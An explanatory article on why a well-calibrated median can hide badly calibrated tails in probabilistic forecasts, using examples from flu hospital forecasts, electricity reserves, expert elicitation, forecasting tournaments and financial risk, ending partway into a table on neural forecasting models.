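# Why calibration at the median can hide failure in the tails of probabilistic forecasts

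## Quantile forecasts and how their calibration is checked

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity, while a point forecast gives a single value. Meteorologists developed much of the practice. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list flood risk, renewable energy, financial risk management and epidemiology among the fields where such forecasts are now routine. A forecaster can publish a whole probability distribution or only some points on it, called quantiles. The second form is called a quantile forecast.

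The United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, runs FluSight, a programme in which academic and industry teams predict weekly hospital admissions for influenza and the CDC combines their predictions. For each week and place, a team submits 23 quantiles. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* lists them as the 1st percentile, the 2.5th, every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th, the 97.5th and the 99th. In CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), the combined forecast of mid-November 2026 gave a likely range of 8,300 to 34,400 admissions for the week ending 28 November.

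Four quantiles are enough to explain the method. The values below are invented.

| Quantile level (τ) | Stated weekly admissions | Probability of a higher outcome | Outcomes that should lie above, in 200 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9,000 | 90% | 180 |
| 0.50 (the median) | 15,000 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.90 | 30,000 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50,000 | 1% | 2 |

The quantile level, τ, is the probability that the forecaster assigns to the outcome falling at or below the stated value. A percentile is a quantile with its level given in percent, so the 90th percentile is the quantile at τ = 0.9. This forecast assigns a probability of 1% to admissions above 50,000 but doesn't indicate whether a very bad week would bring 55,000 or 150,000. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025), which analyses the 2023–24 FluSight forecasts, counts this as a drawback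 of the quantile format.

### Counting exceedances

A single week cannot show whether such a forecast was right. If 32,000 patients arrive, the outcome lies above the 90th percentile, but that should happen in one week out of ten anyway. The evaluator therefore collects many forecasts and, for each quantile level, counts the outcomes that lie above the stated quantile. Dividing by the number of forecasts gives the exceedance rate:

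exceedance rate at τ = (1/T) × Σ 1{yₜ > qₜ(τ)}

Here T is the number of forecasts, yₜ is the outcome of forecast t, qₜ(τ) is the quantile the forecaster stated for it, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. A set of forecasts is calibrated at level τ if the empirical rate, the share of outcomes above their stated quantiles, matches the nominal rate, 1 − τ. With 200 forecasts, about 100 outcomes should lie above the median, about 20 above the 90th percentile and about 2 above the 99th.

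The stated values can change every week. A forecaster might put the 90th percentile at 12,000 in October and 60,000 in January, and the count still works because it records only whether each outcome fell above or below the quantile. It doesn't record how far above or below, so an outcome one patient above the 99th percentile and an outcome at three times that value each add one to the total.

Some evaluators count the complement, the share of outcomes at or below the quantile, which should equal τ. Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023) do this at 100 equally spaced levels in *Parity Calibration* and plot the observed share against the nominal one in a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal.

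### Central intervals and the probability integral transform

Published evaluations often report intervals instead of single quantiles. A central interval is the range between two quantiles that leave equal probability on each side. In the hospital example, the central 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, 9,000, to the 90th, 30,000. The share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals, called their coverage, should be 80%.

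Coverage can mislead because it counts outcomes above and below the interval together. Of 200 outcomes, 40 should fall outside the 80% interval, 20 on each side. If 38 fall above it and 2 below, coverage is still exactly 80%, but 19% of outcomes exceed the forecast 90th percentile, nearly double the nominal 10%. Readers planning for high outcomes therefore need the two counts reported separately.

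If the forecaster supplies a whole distribution, the evaluator can check all levels at once using the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT value of an outcome is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below it. In the example, a week with 15,000 admissions has a PIT value of 0.5 and a week with 30,000 has a PIT value of 0.9. For a calibrated forecaster, a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Conversely, Gneiting and Resin (2021) point out in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that, for continuous outcomes, evenly spread PIT values imply correct coverage for intervals between any two quantiles.

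Evaluators usually draw the PIT values as a histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate and explain how to read the shape. A U shape often means the forecast distributions are too narrow, so outcomes pile up at both ends. A hump means they are too wide, and a triangle points to bias.

The exceedance rate at τ = 0.9 is the share of PIT values above 0.9, and the rate at any other level can be computed the same way. A PIT histogram loses some of this information because it groups the values into bins. With 20 bins, the last bin holds every value from 0.95 to 1. If 5% of outcomes exceed the forecast 95th percentile, that bin has the correct height, even if most of those outcomes also exceed the 99th percentile.

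### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing little about the future. Gneiting and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer draws a number μ, which can be thought of as the latest state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts this second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

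Both forecasters produce essentially flat PIT histograms. The central 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological forecaster, but their average widths were 3.29 and 4.65. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes, while calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes jointly. Gneiting and colleagues advise forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce narrow intervals if they don't have to be calibrated.

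The simulation also included a forecaster, adapted from an earlier example by Hamill, whose forecasts were all either off-centre or too wide. The errors offset one another almost perfectly, so the histogram again looked flat. A flat histogram is therefore necessary but not sufficient for ideal forecasts. A stricter evaluator also checks conditional calibration, which requires the same agreement within groups defined by what the forecaster knew at the time.

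### Pinball loss and the CRPS

Scores put calibration and sharpness into one number, and lower is better for both of the scores described here. The pinball loss scores a single quantile forecast q at level τ against an outcome y:

L(q, y) = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

If a forecast puts the 90th percentile at 30,000 admissions, an outcome of 35,000 receives a penalty of 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500, while an outcome of 25,000, equally far from the forecast, receives 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. With this unequal weighting, the average penalty is lowest when the forecast q is the true quantile at level τ (here 0.9). Raising q by one admission reduces the penalty by τ when the outcome lies above q and increases it by 1 − τ when the outcome lies below, and the two effects balance on average when the outcome has probability 1 − τ of lying above q.

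The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a whole distribution and equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. The usual formula is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x. If a forecaster gives 10,000 and 20,000 admissions a probability of one half each, and 20,000 arrive, F is 0.5 between the two values where it should have been 0, and the score is 0.5² × 10,000 = 2,500 admissions.

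Waghmare and Ziegel classify the CRPS as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the distribution they believe. The CRPS also distinguishes between forecasters whose PIT histograms look the same. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.56 and the climatological forecaster had 0.78.

### Who relies on the upper quantiles

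A hospital that staffed its wards for the median week would be short of staff in half of all weeks. Planners who must prepare for bad outcomes use higher quantiles, and they often decide in advance how much risk of a shortfall to accept. The quantile forecast then gives the number of beds, megawatts or metres needed to keep the risk at that level.

The U.S. National Hurricane Center's *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) gives, for each place on the threatened coast, the height that the water has about a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, which is a 90th percentile. The Center derives this height from hundreds of simulated surges that allow for errors in the storm's forecast track and intensity, and it tells residents to prepare for that height. The corresponding figure in finance is value-at-risk, a high quantile of the loss distribution. Risk managers have long tested it by counting exceedances.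 *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) describes the classic tests as checks on how often losses exceed the quantile and whether those exceedances are independent of one another.

In electricity markets, the choice of quantile level affects both the cost of reserves and their dependability. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, buys reserves a day ahead against errors in its forecast of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024) describes the original plan, in which a statistical model of past forecast errors sets the upward requirement at the 97.5th percentile and the downward one at the 2.5th. For the launch on 1 May 2026, CAISO moved to the 90th percentile. In CAISO's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting*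 (2026), staff of the state's utilities commission estimated the resulting reduction in reserve awards at roughly 30 to 40% and asked for an even lower level to save customers money. The California Energy Storage Alliance did not oppose the launch settings but warned that they would make the reserves less dependable.

An argument of this kind assumes that the percentile is calibrated, since otherwise it is only a label. CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026) checks the reserves against a coverage target of 90%. In the operator's own area, the downward requirement covered 94% of cases in May, so errors exceeded it in 6% of cases instead of 10%. In June, the requirements in both directions covered more than the target. The operator had bought more reserves than its own rule called for. Too little coverage does more harm. A hospital that keeps enough beds for its 99th percentile expects to run out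 about once in 100 weeks, but if demand exceeds that level in 6% of weeks, it runs out about three times a year.

A correct count at the median does almost nothing to rule out poor calibration in the tails. If 100 of 200 outcomes lie above the median, anywhere from 0 to 100 of them may also lie above the 99th percentile. If 12 do, the median is still perfectly calibrated, but outcomes exceed the 99th percentile six times as often as they should. This can easily happen when outcomes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are more common than under a bell curve. Forecasts in actual use show a similar difference in calibration between the middle of the distribution and its outer parts. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, examined the CDC's combined national flu forecast for the 2022–23 season.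 Its central 50% intervals contained 57.7% of outcomes, somewhat more than they should, but its central 95% intervals contained only 80.8%. These figures are rough because they cover only 14 weeks of forecasts. Still, about one outcome in five fell outside the 95% intervals, when only one in twenty should have, and nobody could have guessed this from the 50% intervals, which were if anything too wide.

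## What a calibration check at the median measures

Counting the outcomes above the median uses only that one value from each forecast distribution. The count therefore tests location, meaning whether the forecasts are too high or too low as a set. It does not measure their width or the shape of their tails.

### The exceedance rate at every level

Suppose outcomes follow a continuous distribution G and the forecaster states a distribution F. The forecast quantile at level τ is F⁻¹(τ), the value at which F reaches τ. The true probability of an outcome at or below that value is G(F⁻¹(τ)), so in the long run the exceedance rate is

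E(τ) = 1 − G(F⁻¹(τ))

If F and G are the same distribution, E(τ) equals 1 − τ at every level. If they differ, a correct median fixes the curve at only one point, E(0.5) = 0.5. Above that level, the curve must stay between 0 and 0.5, and it can't rise with τ, because raising a value can't increase the share of outcomes above it. Any falling curve that meets these conditions is possible, since a forecaster could produce it by stating G⁻¹(1 − E(τ)) as the quantile at level τ.

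Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Every stated quantile is then half as far from the median as it should be.

| Quantile level (τ) | True quantile | Stated quantile | Nominal exceedance rate | Actual exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
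| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 25% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 5% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1% | 12% |

Outcomes exceed the forecast's 75th percentile about one and a half times as often as the nominal rate, and its 99th percentile about twelve times as often. A planner who prepares for the 99th percentile therefore faces a shortfall in about one case in eight, instead of the expected one in 100. Collecting more outcomes would not expose this error in a median check, because the forecast median is exactly right.

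A check at the median also misses the opposite error, overstating the spread. If the forecaster states a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, half of the outcomes still lie above the median, but only 0.5% exceed the stated 90th percentile and about 0.05% exceed the 95th. The planner then pays for protection that is almost never needed.

### Correct coverage with misses on one side

Checking a central interval as well as the median helps only partly, because coverage does not separate misses above the interval from misses below it. If a central 80% interval has correct coverage, 20% of outcomes fall outside it, and anywhere from none to all of these can be above the forecast 90th percentile. The share of outcomes above that percentile can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20%. This range is narrower than the 0 to 50% allowed by a correct median alone, but it still includes rates up to twice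 the nominal 10%.

A forecast of skewed outcomes can pass checks of both its median and its interval coverage while misstating the tails. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, the true median is 6.9 minutes and the true 90th percentile is 23 minutes. A forecaster could state the median correctly but set an 80% interval that extends 9.2 minutes to each side of it. This interval ends at 16.1 minutes and starts below zero, where no waiting time can fall. It contains 80% of waits, so both the median and the coverage pass. But all the misses are above the interval, so 20% of waits exceed the stated 90th percentile instead of 10%.

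In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) study the same problem in split conformal prediction, a popular method for building intervals. A forecaster fits a model on one part of the data and measures its absolute errors on another part. For a 90% interval, the forecaster finds the value that about 90% of these errors do not exceed, then extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new point forecast. The interval contains the new outcome with a probability of at least 90% if the old and new observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it limits only the total miss rate, and the misses may be split in any proportion between outcomes above and below the interval.

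In 500 simulations of 3,000 observations each from a skewed Student t distribution with a long lower tail, the standard 90% interval contained 90.5% of outcomes, close to its target. But almost all the misses were on one side, with about 9.5% of outcomes below the lower bound, nearly twice the intended 5%. An interval based on a normal distribution had higher overall coverage, at 93.7%, but 6.3% of outcomes still fell below its lower bound, also more than intended.

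Their remedy is to calibrate the two bounds separately. The forecaster keeps the sign of each error, sets the upper bound from how far outcomes lie above the forecasts and the lower bound from how far they lie below, and aims for 95% coverage at each bound. In the skewed simulation, this gave coverage of 95.2% at the lower bound and 95.9% at the upper one, with intervals about 15% wider on average. With normal outcomes, where the standard method already divided the misses evenly, the intervals were only about 0.5% wider.

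The sign of each error matters because a bound that starts too high can move down only if some recorded errors are negative. A variant built from forecast quantiles recorded the error as zero whenever the outcome lay on the safe side of the quantile, so its upper coverage stayed at 100%.

Cuonzo and Deliu also forecast daily returns for three exchange-traded funds: a broad US share fund over 2018–2025, and a leveraged technology fund and an energy fund over 2019–2021. They aimed for 10% of returns below the lower bound. For all three funds, too many returns fell below it and too few rose above the upper bound, both with the standard conformal intervals and with a common volatility model used on its own. The lower bound is the investor's value-at-risk, so both methods understated the risk of loss. The separately calibrated bounds came closest to the target.

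### Household electricity demand

In a benchmark of household electricity forecasts, a model's calibration at the median did little to predict its calibration at the 90th percentile. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, compared 24 forecasting set-ups on smart-meter data from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The calibration results cover 12,768 forecasts from each set-up, made one to seven days ahead. The highest quantile level is 0.9.

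Two of the models, LightGBM and XGBoost, are tree ensembles, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. In an earlier run, the tree models were trained to minimise squared error, which fits the mean. Daily consumption is skewed to the right, so the mean lies above the median, and 57% of outcomes fell below the value given as the median. Neupane switched to absolute error, which fits the median, and the share fell to 51%, close to the correct 50%. The 80% intervals still covered only 73 to 74% of outcomes.

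The table gives the results for these models and three others. TimesFM-2.5 is a forecasting model pre-trained on a large collection of time series and used here without further training. The combination averages the quantiles of seven models. The seasonal-naive method repeats the most recent value from the same weekday and assumes normally distributed errors.

| Forecasting method | Outcomes above the median (nominal 50%) | Outcomes above the 90th percentile (nominal 10%) | Outcomes at or below the 10th percentile (nominal 10%) | Coverage of the 80% interval |
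|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 49.4% | 14.7% | 11.9% | 73% |
| XGBoost | 47.2% | 12.9% | 13.0% | 74% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 51.5% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 81% |
| Combination of seven models | 49.5% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 81% |
| Seasonal-naive | 50.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% | 86% |

Neupane lists these rates for ten set-ups. LightGBM is third closest to 50% at the median but furthest from 10% at the 90th percentile. The seasonal-naive method has the best-calibrated median, yet its intervals are too wide. TimesFM-2.5 is further off at the median than either of them but almost exact at the 90th percentile. Someone choosing a model by its median rate would therefore have rejected TimesFM-2.5, even though it is one of the better models for upper quantiles.

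Point accuracy was no better as a guide to the quality of the probabilistic forecasts. XGBoost had a smaller average absolute error than any of the neural networks that Neupane trained from scratch, but it ranked only 15th of 24 on the CRPS. Neupane attributes this low rank to its narrow intervals. Calibration also changed with the forecast horizon. The 80% intervals from DeepAR with weather inputs, one of those networks, covered 78% of outcomes one day ahead and 52% thirty days ahead, because they did not widen as uncertainty grew. The simplest method, which repeats the last observed value, had 80% intervals that were too wide, covering 99% of outcomes over the 30-day horizon.

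These errors are small compared with those in the half-spread example. An exceedance rate of 14.7% instead of 10% would raise the number of days above the forecast 90th percentile from about 37 to 54 a year. The rates at the 90th percentile can't show how the same models would have done at the 99th, which remains unknown.

### Experts and Cooke's method

People who give probabilistic forecasts can make the same errors, and Cooke's Classical Model, an expert judgment method dating from 1991, tests for them. Experts typically state a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each unknown quantity. Some of the quantities are seed variables, whose true values the analyst knows and the experts do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes this empirical control as the feature that distinguishes the method from other protocols in use.

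The three percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, with nominal probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many true values fall in each range and calculates the probability that a calibrated expert would produce counts at least this far from the expected counts. That probability, a p-value, is the expert's calibration score. It helps determine how much weight the expert gets when the analyst combines several experts' forecasts.

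For a calibrated expert who answers 20 seed questions, the expected counts in the four ranges are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert whose actual counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 would pass a median check, because 10 values lie on each side of the median. But 8 of the 20 values lie outside the expert's 90% intervals, where there should be 2. The usual approximation gives a calibration score of about 0.006, so the expert would get little weight. Because the two outer ranges are counted separately, having too few low misses can't offset having too many high ones.

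*Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) analyses 6,761 such forecasts from 49 studies. It defines an expert's location bias as the gap between 50% and the share of true values above the expert's medians. For 70 experts the bias was exactly zero, but they could still be biased in their lowest and highest ranges, which a median check does not test. At the other extreme, some experts had every true value on the same side of their medians. An alternative test based on the CRPS missed the location bias of experts whose share was at least 20 percentage points from 50%, so the simple count is still useful alongside a score for the whole distribution.

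The same paper remarks that underconfidence is rare in expert judgment, which means that when experts' intervals have the wrong width, they are usually too narrow, as in the half-spread example. The remark is general and doesn't give the rate at which true values exceed experts' 95th percentiles.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a new way of combining experts' forecasts on seed variables, which are quantities whose true values are known. The data came from a Delft University of Technology database that Cooke and Goossens described in 2008, with 45 studies and more than 7,000 elicited distributions. The new method beat a randomly selected expert more clearly than it beat Cooke's performance-weighted combination, which suggests that weighting experts by their record on known quantities has some value.

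Critics noted in 2008 and 2011 that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst picks. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* adds that the standard calculation assumes independent seeds. If the seeds are positively dependent, for example because one cause pushes several true values up together, the test rejects calibrated experts more often than it should. A low score is then weaker evidence of overconfidence than it appears.

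### Forecasting tournaments

Online tournaments collect whole distributions from many people, and one of them allows a rough check of calibration at both the median and the 10th percentile. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the platform Metaculus, covering benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the platform's combined forecast for the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

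Prieto found no evidence of bias when all questions were pooled. The PIT values, arranged so that a high value always meant faster progress than forecast, were statistically compatible with an even spread. But errors in opposite directions had offset one another across categories. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of relevant papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain this.

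Offsetting errors of this kind can miscalibrate the upper quantiles without changing the number of outcomes above the median, even if the forecaster judges the spread correctly. Suppose all the distributions are normal, and the outcomes centre one standard deviation above the forecast median for half of the questions and one standard deviation below it for the other half. Over the whole set, 50% of outcomes exceed the median, but 20% exceed the 90th percentile and nearly 5% exceed the 99th.

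Prieto doesn't give the share of outcomes outside the 10th to 90th percentile range, but another finding allows a rough estimate. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five of the outcomes below the median should fall that low. If about half of all outcomes were below the median, as the lack of pooled bias suggests, then more than a quarter of all outcomes were below the 10th percentile, instead of a tenth. That is already more than the 20% that should fall outside the range on both sides combined.

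This estimate is compatible with the pooled test, because the test is weak with only 69 outcomes. It rejects an even spread only if the observed share at or below some level differs from the nominal share by at least about 16 percentage points, so a share of 25% below the 10th percentile would pass.

In the forum discussion of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus employee asked how far the category results might be a statistical artefact. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but thought the evidence in the other categories was much weaker. The largest misses on computing power came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics processors, which Prieto attributed to supply disruptions after the COVID-19 pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Because these misses shared a cause, they are weaker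 evidence about a forecaster's habits than the same number of unrelated misses would be.

A second tournament also produced errors in opposite directions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute released its accuracy report in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology.

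The AI results include the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

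If these are probabilities of progress at least as fast as what occurred, three of the four outcomes lay beyond the superforecasters' 90th percentile and one lay beyond the experts'. The four questions all depended on how fast language models improved, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would. Still, the superforecasters both set their medians too low and assigned little probability to progress as fast as what occurred.

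For climate technology, the institute compares outcomes with median forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against medians of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against medians of 0.32 and 0.60 million. These large misses don't show that the forecasts were poorly calibrated in the tails. A forecaster with a median of 0.32 million tonnes could have had a distribution wide enough to put the 10th percentile below 0.01 million.

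The same difficulty affects a more recent survey of 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answer with the outcome for five benchmarks, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. The median here is the middle answer among the respondents, not the 50th percentile of one person's forecast. Five of the seven outcomes were above the median answer, which is unremarkable for a set that small.

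Such a count gives equal weight to very different misses. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the median answer was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the median answer was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes most of the revenue miss to unexpectedly fast growth, about 4.8-fold in a year, and part of it to an outdated starting figure in the survey. Whether such a miss is a failure in the upper tail depends on the rest of the forecast. A forecaster with a median of $16 billion and a 90th percentile of $20 billion would have nearly ruled out the outcome, while one with the same median and a 90th percentile of $40 billion would have allowed for it.

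## Heavy tails: right in the middle, wrong at the extremes

In the half-spread example, the stated 75th percentile was wrong, so checking a second percentile would have exposed the error. With heavy tails, though, a forecaster can get the median and both quartiles exactly right and still put the 99th percentile far too low, because the middle of a distribution does not determine how fast its tail falls.

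### How fast a tail falls

A tail is heavy if the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially. In many heavy tails, it falls as a power of the value:

P(Y > y) ≈ C × y^(−α) for large y

Here C is a constant and α is the tail index, with a smaller α meaning a heavier tail. Doubling y divides the probability by 2^α no matter how large y already is, so if α is 3, every doubling divides it by 8. In an exponential tail, every doubling divides the probability by a larger factor than the last, and in a normal tail the factors grow even faster.

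The table compares three symmetric distributions with the same standard deviation. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails. Student's t is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails follow a power law whose index equals its degrees of freedom, here 3.

| Distance above the centre | Normal | Laplace | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 49 |
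| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 320 |
| 8 standard deviations | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

At four standard deviations, the heavy-tailed distribution's probability is about 100 times the normal distribution's. At two standard deviations, however, it is the lowest of the three, so someone who looked only that far out would conclude that the heavy-tailed distribution was the safest.

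The index also determines how far outcomes land beyond a high threshold. In a power-law tail with index 3, outcomes that pass a high threshold u exceed it by about u/2 on average, so the average overshoot grows with the threshold. In an exponential tail it stays constant, and in a normal tail it shrinks.

Financial losses often have tails of this kind. Rawat, Yadav and Prajapati (2026), in *A Bayesian scale-mixture power-asymmetric model for quantile regression*, studied daily losses on the Indian bank index Nifty Bank, the Brazilian share index Ibovespa and the Indian rupee. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, to the largest 5% of losses in each series. Its shape parameter is the reciprocal of the tail index, so the estimates of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.29 correspond to tail indices of about 5.9, 3.8 and 3.4. The uncertainty is large,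 and the 95% interval for Nifty Bank's tail index runs from about 3 to about 50. When they divided each loss by the volatility of the preceding 20 days, the shape estimates fell to between 0.10 and 0.20, so changing volatility accounts for part of the heaviness.

On 23 March 2020, Nifty Bank lost about a sixth of its value, more than ten times its daily standard deviation. Under a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a loss this large would essentially never happen. A Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation gives a loss of this size about once in 5,600 trading days, compared with the 4,480 days in the series.

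### Two normal forecasts of a heavy-tailed outcome

Suppose outcomes follow the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and a forecaster predicts a normal distribution with the correct centre. The forecaster still has to choose a standard deviation, and two reasonable choices lead to different errors.

One way to choose the normal distribution is to match the true quartiles. The true 75th percentile is 0.765, which gives a standard deviation of 1.134. The other way is to match the true variance of 3, which gives a standard deviation of 1.732. The table gives the share of outcomes that exceed each stated quantile.

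| Quantile level (τ) | Nominal exceedance rate | Normal matched at the quartiles | Normal matched on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 16.4% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.64% |

The forecast that matches the true quartiles passes checks at the median, at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and on the coverage of the central 50% interval. The error is still small at the 90th percentile, where about 24 of 200 outcomes would exceed the stated value instead of 20. But outcomes exceed the stated 99th percentile about four times as often as they should, and the stated 99.9th about 20 times as often. The forecaster puts the 99.9th percentile at 3.5, when it is actually 10.2.

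A normal forecast that matches the variance of a heavy-tailed distribution is too wide in the middle, because rare extreme values contribute heavily to that variance. From the 75th to the 95th percentile, too few outcomes exceed the stated quantiles. The quantiles are about right near the 98th percentile, and beyond it too many outcomes exceed them. An evaluator who found 3.3% of outcomes above the stated 95th percentile and advised narrower forecasts would make the 99th percentile worse.

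A forecast with the wrong shape looks correct at the level where the two errors cross. Something similar happened with RiskMetrics, a widely used method that assumes normally distributed returns and calculates value-at-risk by multiplying estimated volatility by a constant. Practitioners commonly found that it worked well, but Pafka and Kondor, in *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, attributed its satisfactory value-at-risk figures mainly to the significance level users had chosen.

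### Changing only the tail shape

In real forecasts, an error in the tail shape usually comes mixed with an error in the spread. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (Zhao and Qiao, 2026) partly separates the two. It forecasts the daily volatility of eight stock indices, including the S&P 500, the DAX and the Nikkei 225, and converts each volatility forecast into a loss threshold in two ways.

With normal tails, they multiplied the volatility forecast by 2.33 to get the loss that should be exceeded on 1% of days (the 99th percentile of losses), and by 1.64 to get the loss that should be exceeded on 5% of days (the 95th percentile). With historical tails, they divided each market's daily returns between March 2013 and August 2022 by the average volatility of the preceding 22 trading days, and used the 1% and 5% points of the results as that market's multipliers. The multipliers stayed fixed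 through a test period from September 2022 to September 2026.

These results are for forecasts five dates ahead from HAR, a simple model that predicts volatility from its latest value and its weekly and monthly averages. A market passes if a standard test of the exceedance rate does not reject the threshold.

| Threshold | Tail shape | Days with a larger loss | Markets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
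| 1% | Normal | 3.0% | 0 of 8 |
| 1% | Historical | 0.8% | 8 of 8 |
| 5% | Normal | 7.1% | 2 of 8 |
| 5% | Historical | 3.7% | 2 of 8 |

At 1%, the historical tails passed in every market, while the normal tails passed in none. At 5%, both mostly failed, the normal thresholds because they were too low and the historical ones because they were too high. The neural network that Zhao and Qiao proposed, which adjusts the HAR forecast, gave the same counts at 1%. The contrast was less complete for forecasts one and 22 dates ahead, where the historical 1% thresholds passed in five or six markets and the normal ones in at most one. A pass at 1% is fairly weak evidence, since each market had only about ten expected exceedances.

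Zhao and Qiao attribute the result to how such forecasts are built. The volatility model supplies a scale that changes daily, and a fixed distribution of standardised returns converts that scale into a threshold. That distribution can be right at one quantile and too cautious at another, so they recommend checking calibration at the quantile the user intends to rely on.

The historical multipliers correct the scale as well as the shape, because the study measures volatility from each day's high and low prices, while losses are measured from open to close. If standardised returns were normal and the only problem were that the scale was too small, the 7.1% rate at the 5% threshold would imply a rate of roughly 1.9% at the 1% threshold. The observed rate was 3.0%, so the tail must also be heavier than that of a normal distribution.

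At the 1% level, the tail shape mattered more than the choice of volatility model. Zhao and Qiao scored each threshold together with the forecast average loss beyond it, and lower scores were better. One day ahead, switching the HAR model from normal to historical tails lowered its score by 0.23, while the best and worst of seven volatility models with normal tails differed by 0.07. At the 5% level, the same switch lowered the score by 0.03.

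A comparison of neural networks shows the same divergence between moderate and extreme levels. In *DeepLévy*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of the forecasting network DeepAR that differed only in the distribution they produced. They also trained their own model, DeepLévy, which combines three stable distributions. Except for the normal distribution, stable distributions have tails that follow a power law with an index below 2. The results are averages across hourly Bitcoin returns, daily COVID-19 cases and simulated data.

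| Forecast distribution | Above the 75th percentile (nominal 25%) | Above the 90th (nominal 10%) | Above the 99.5th (nominal 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
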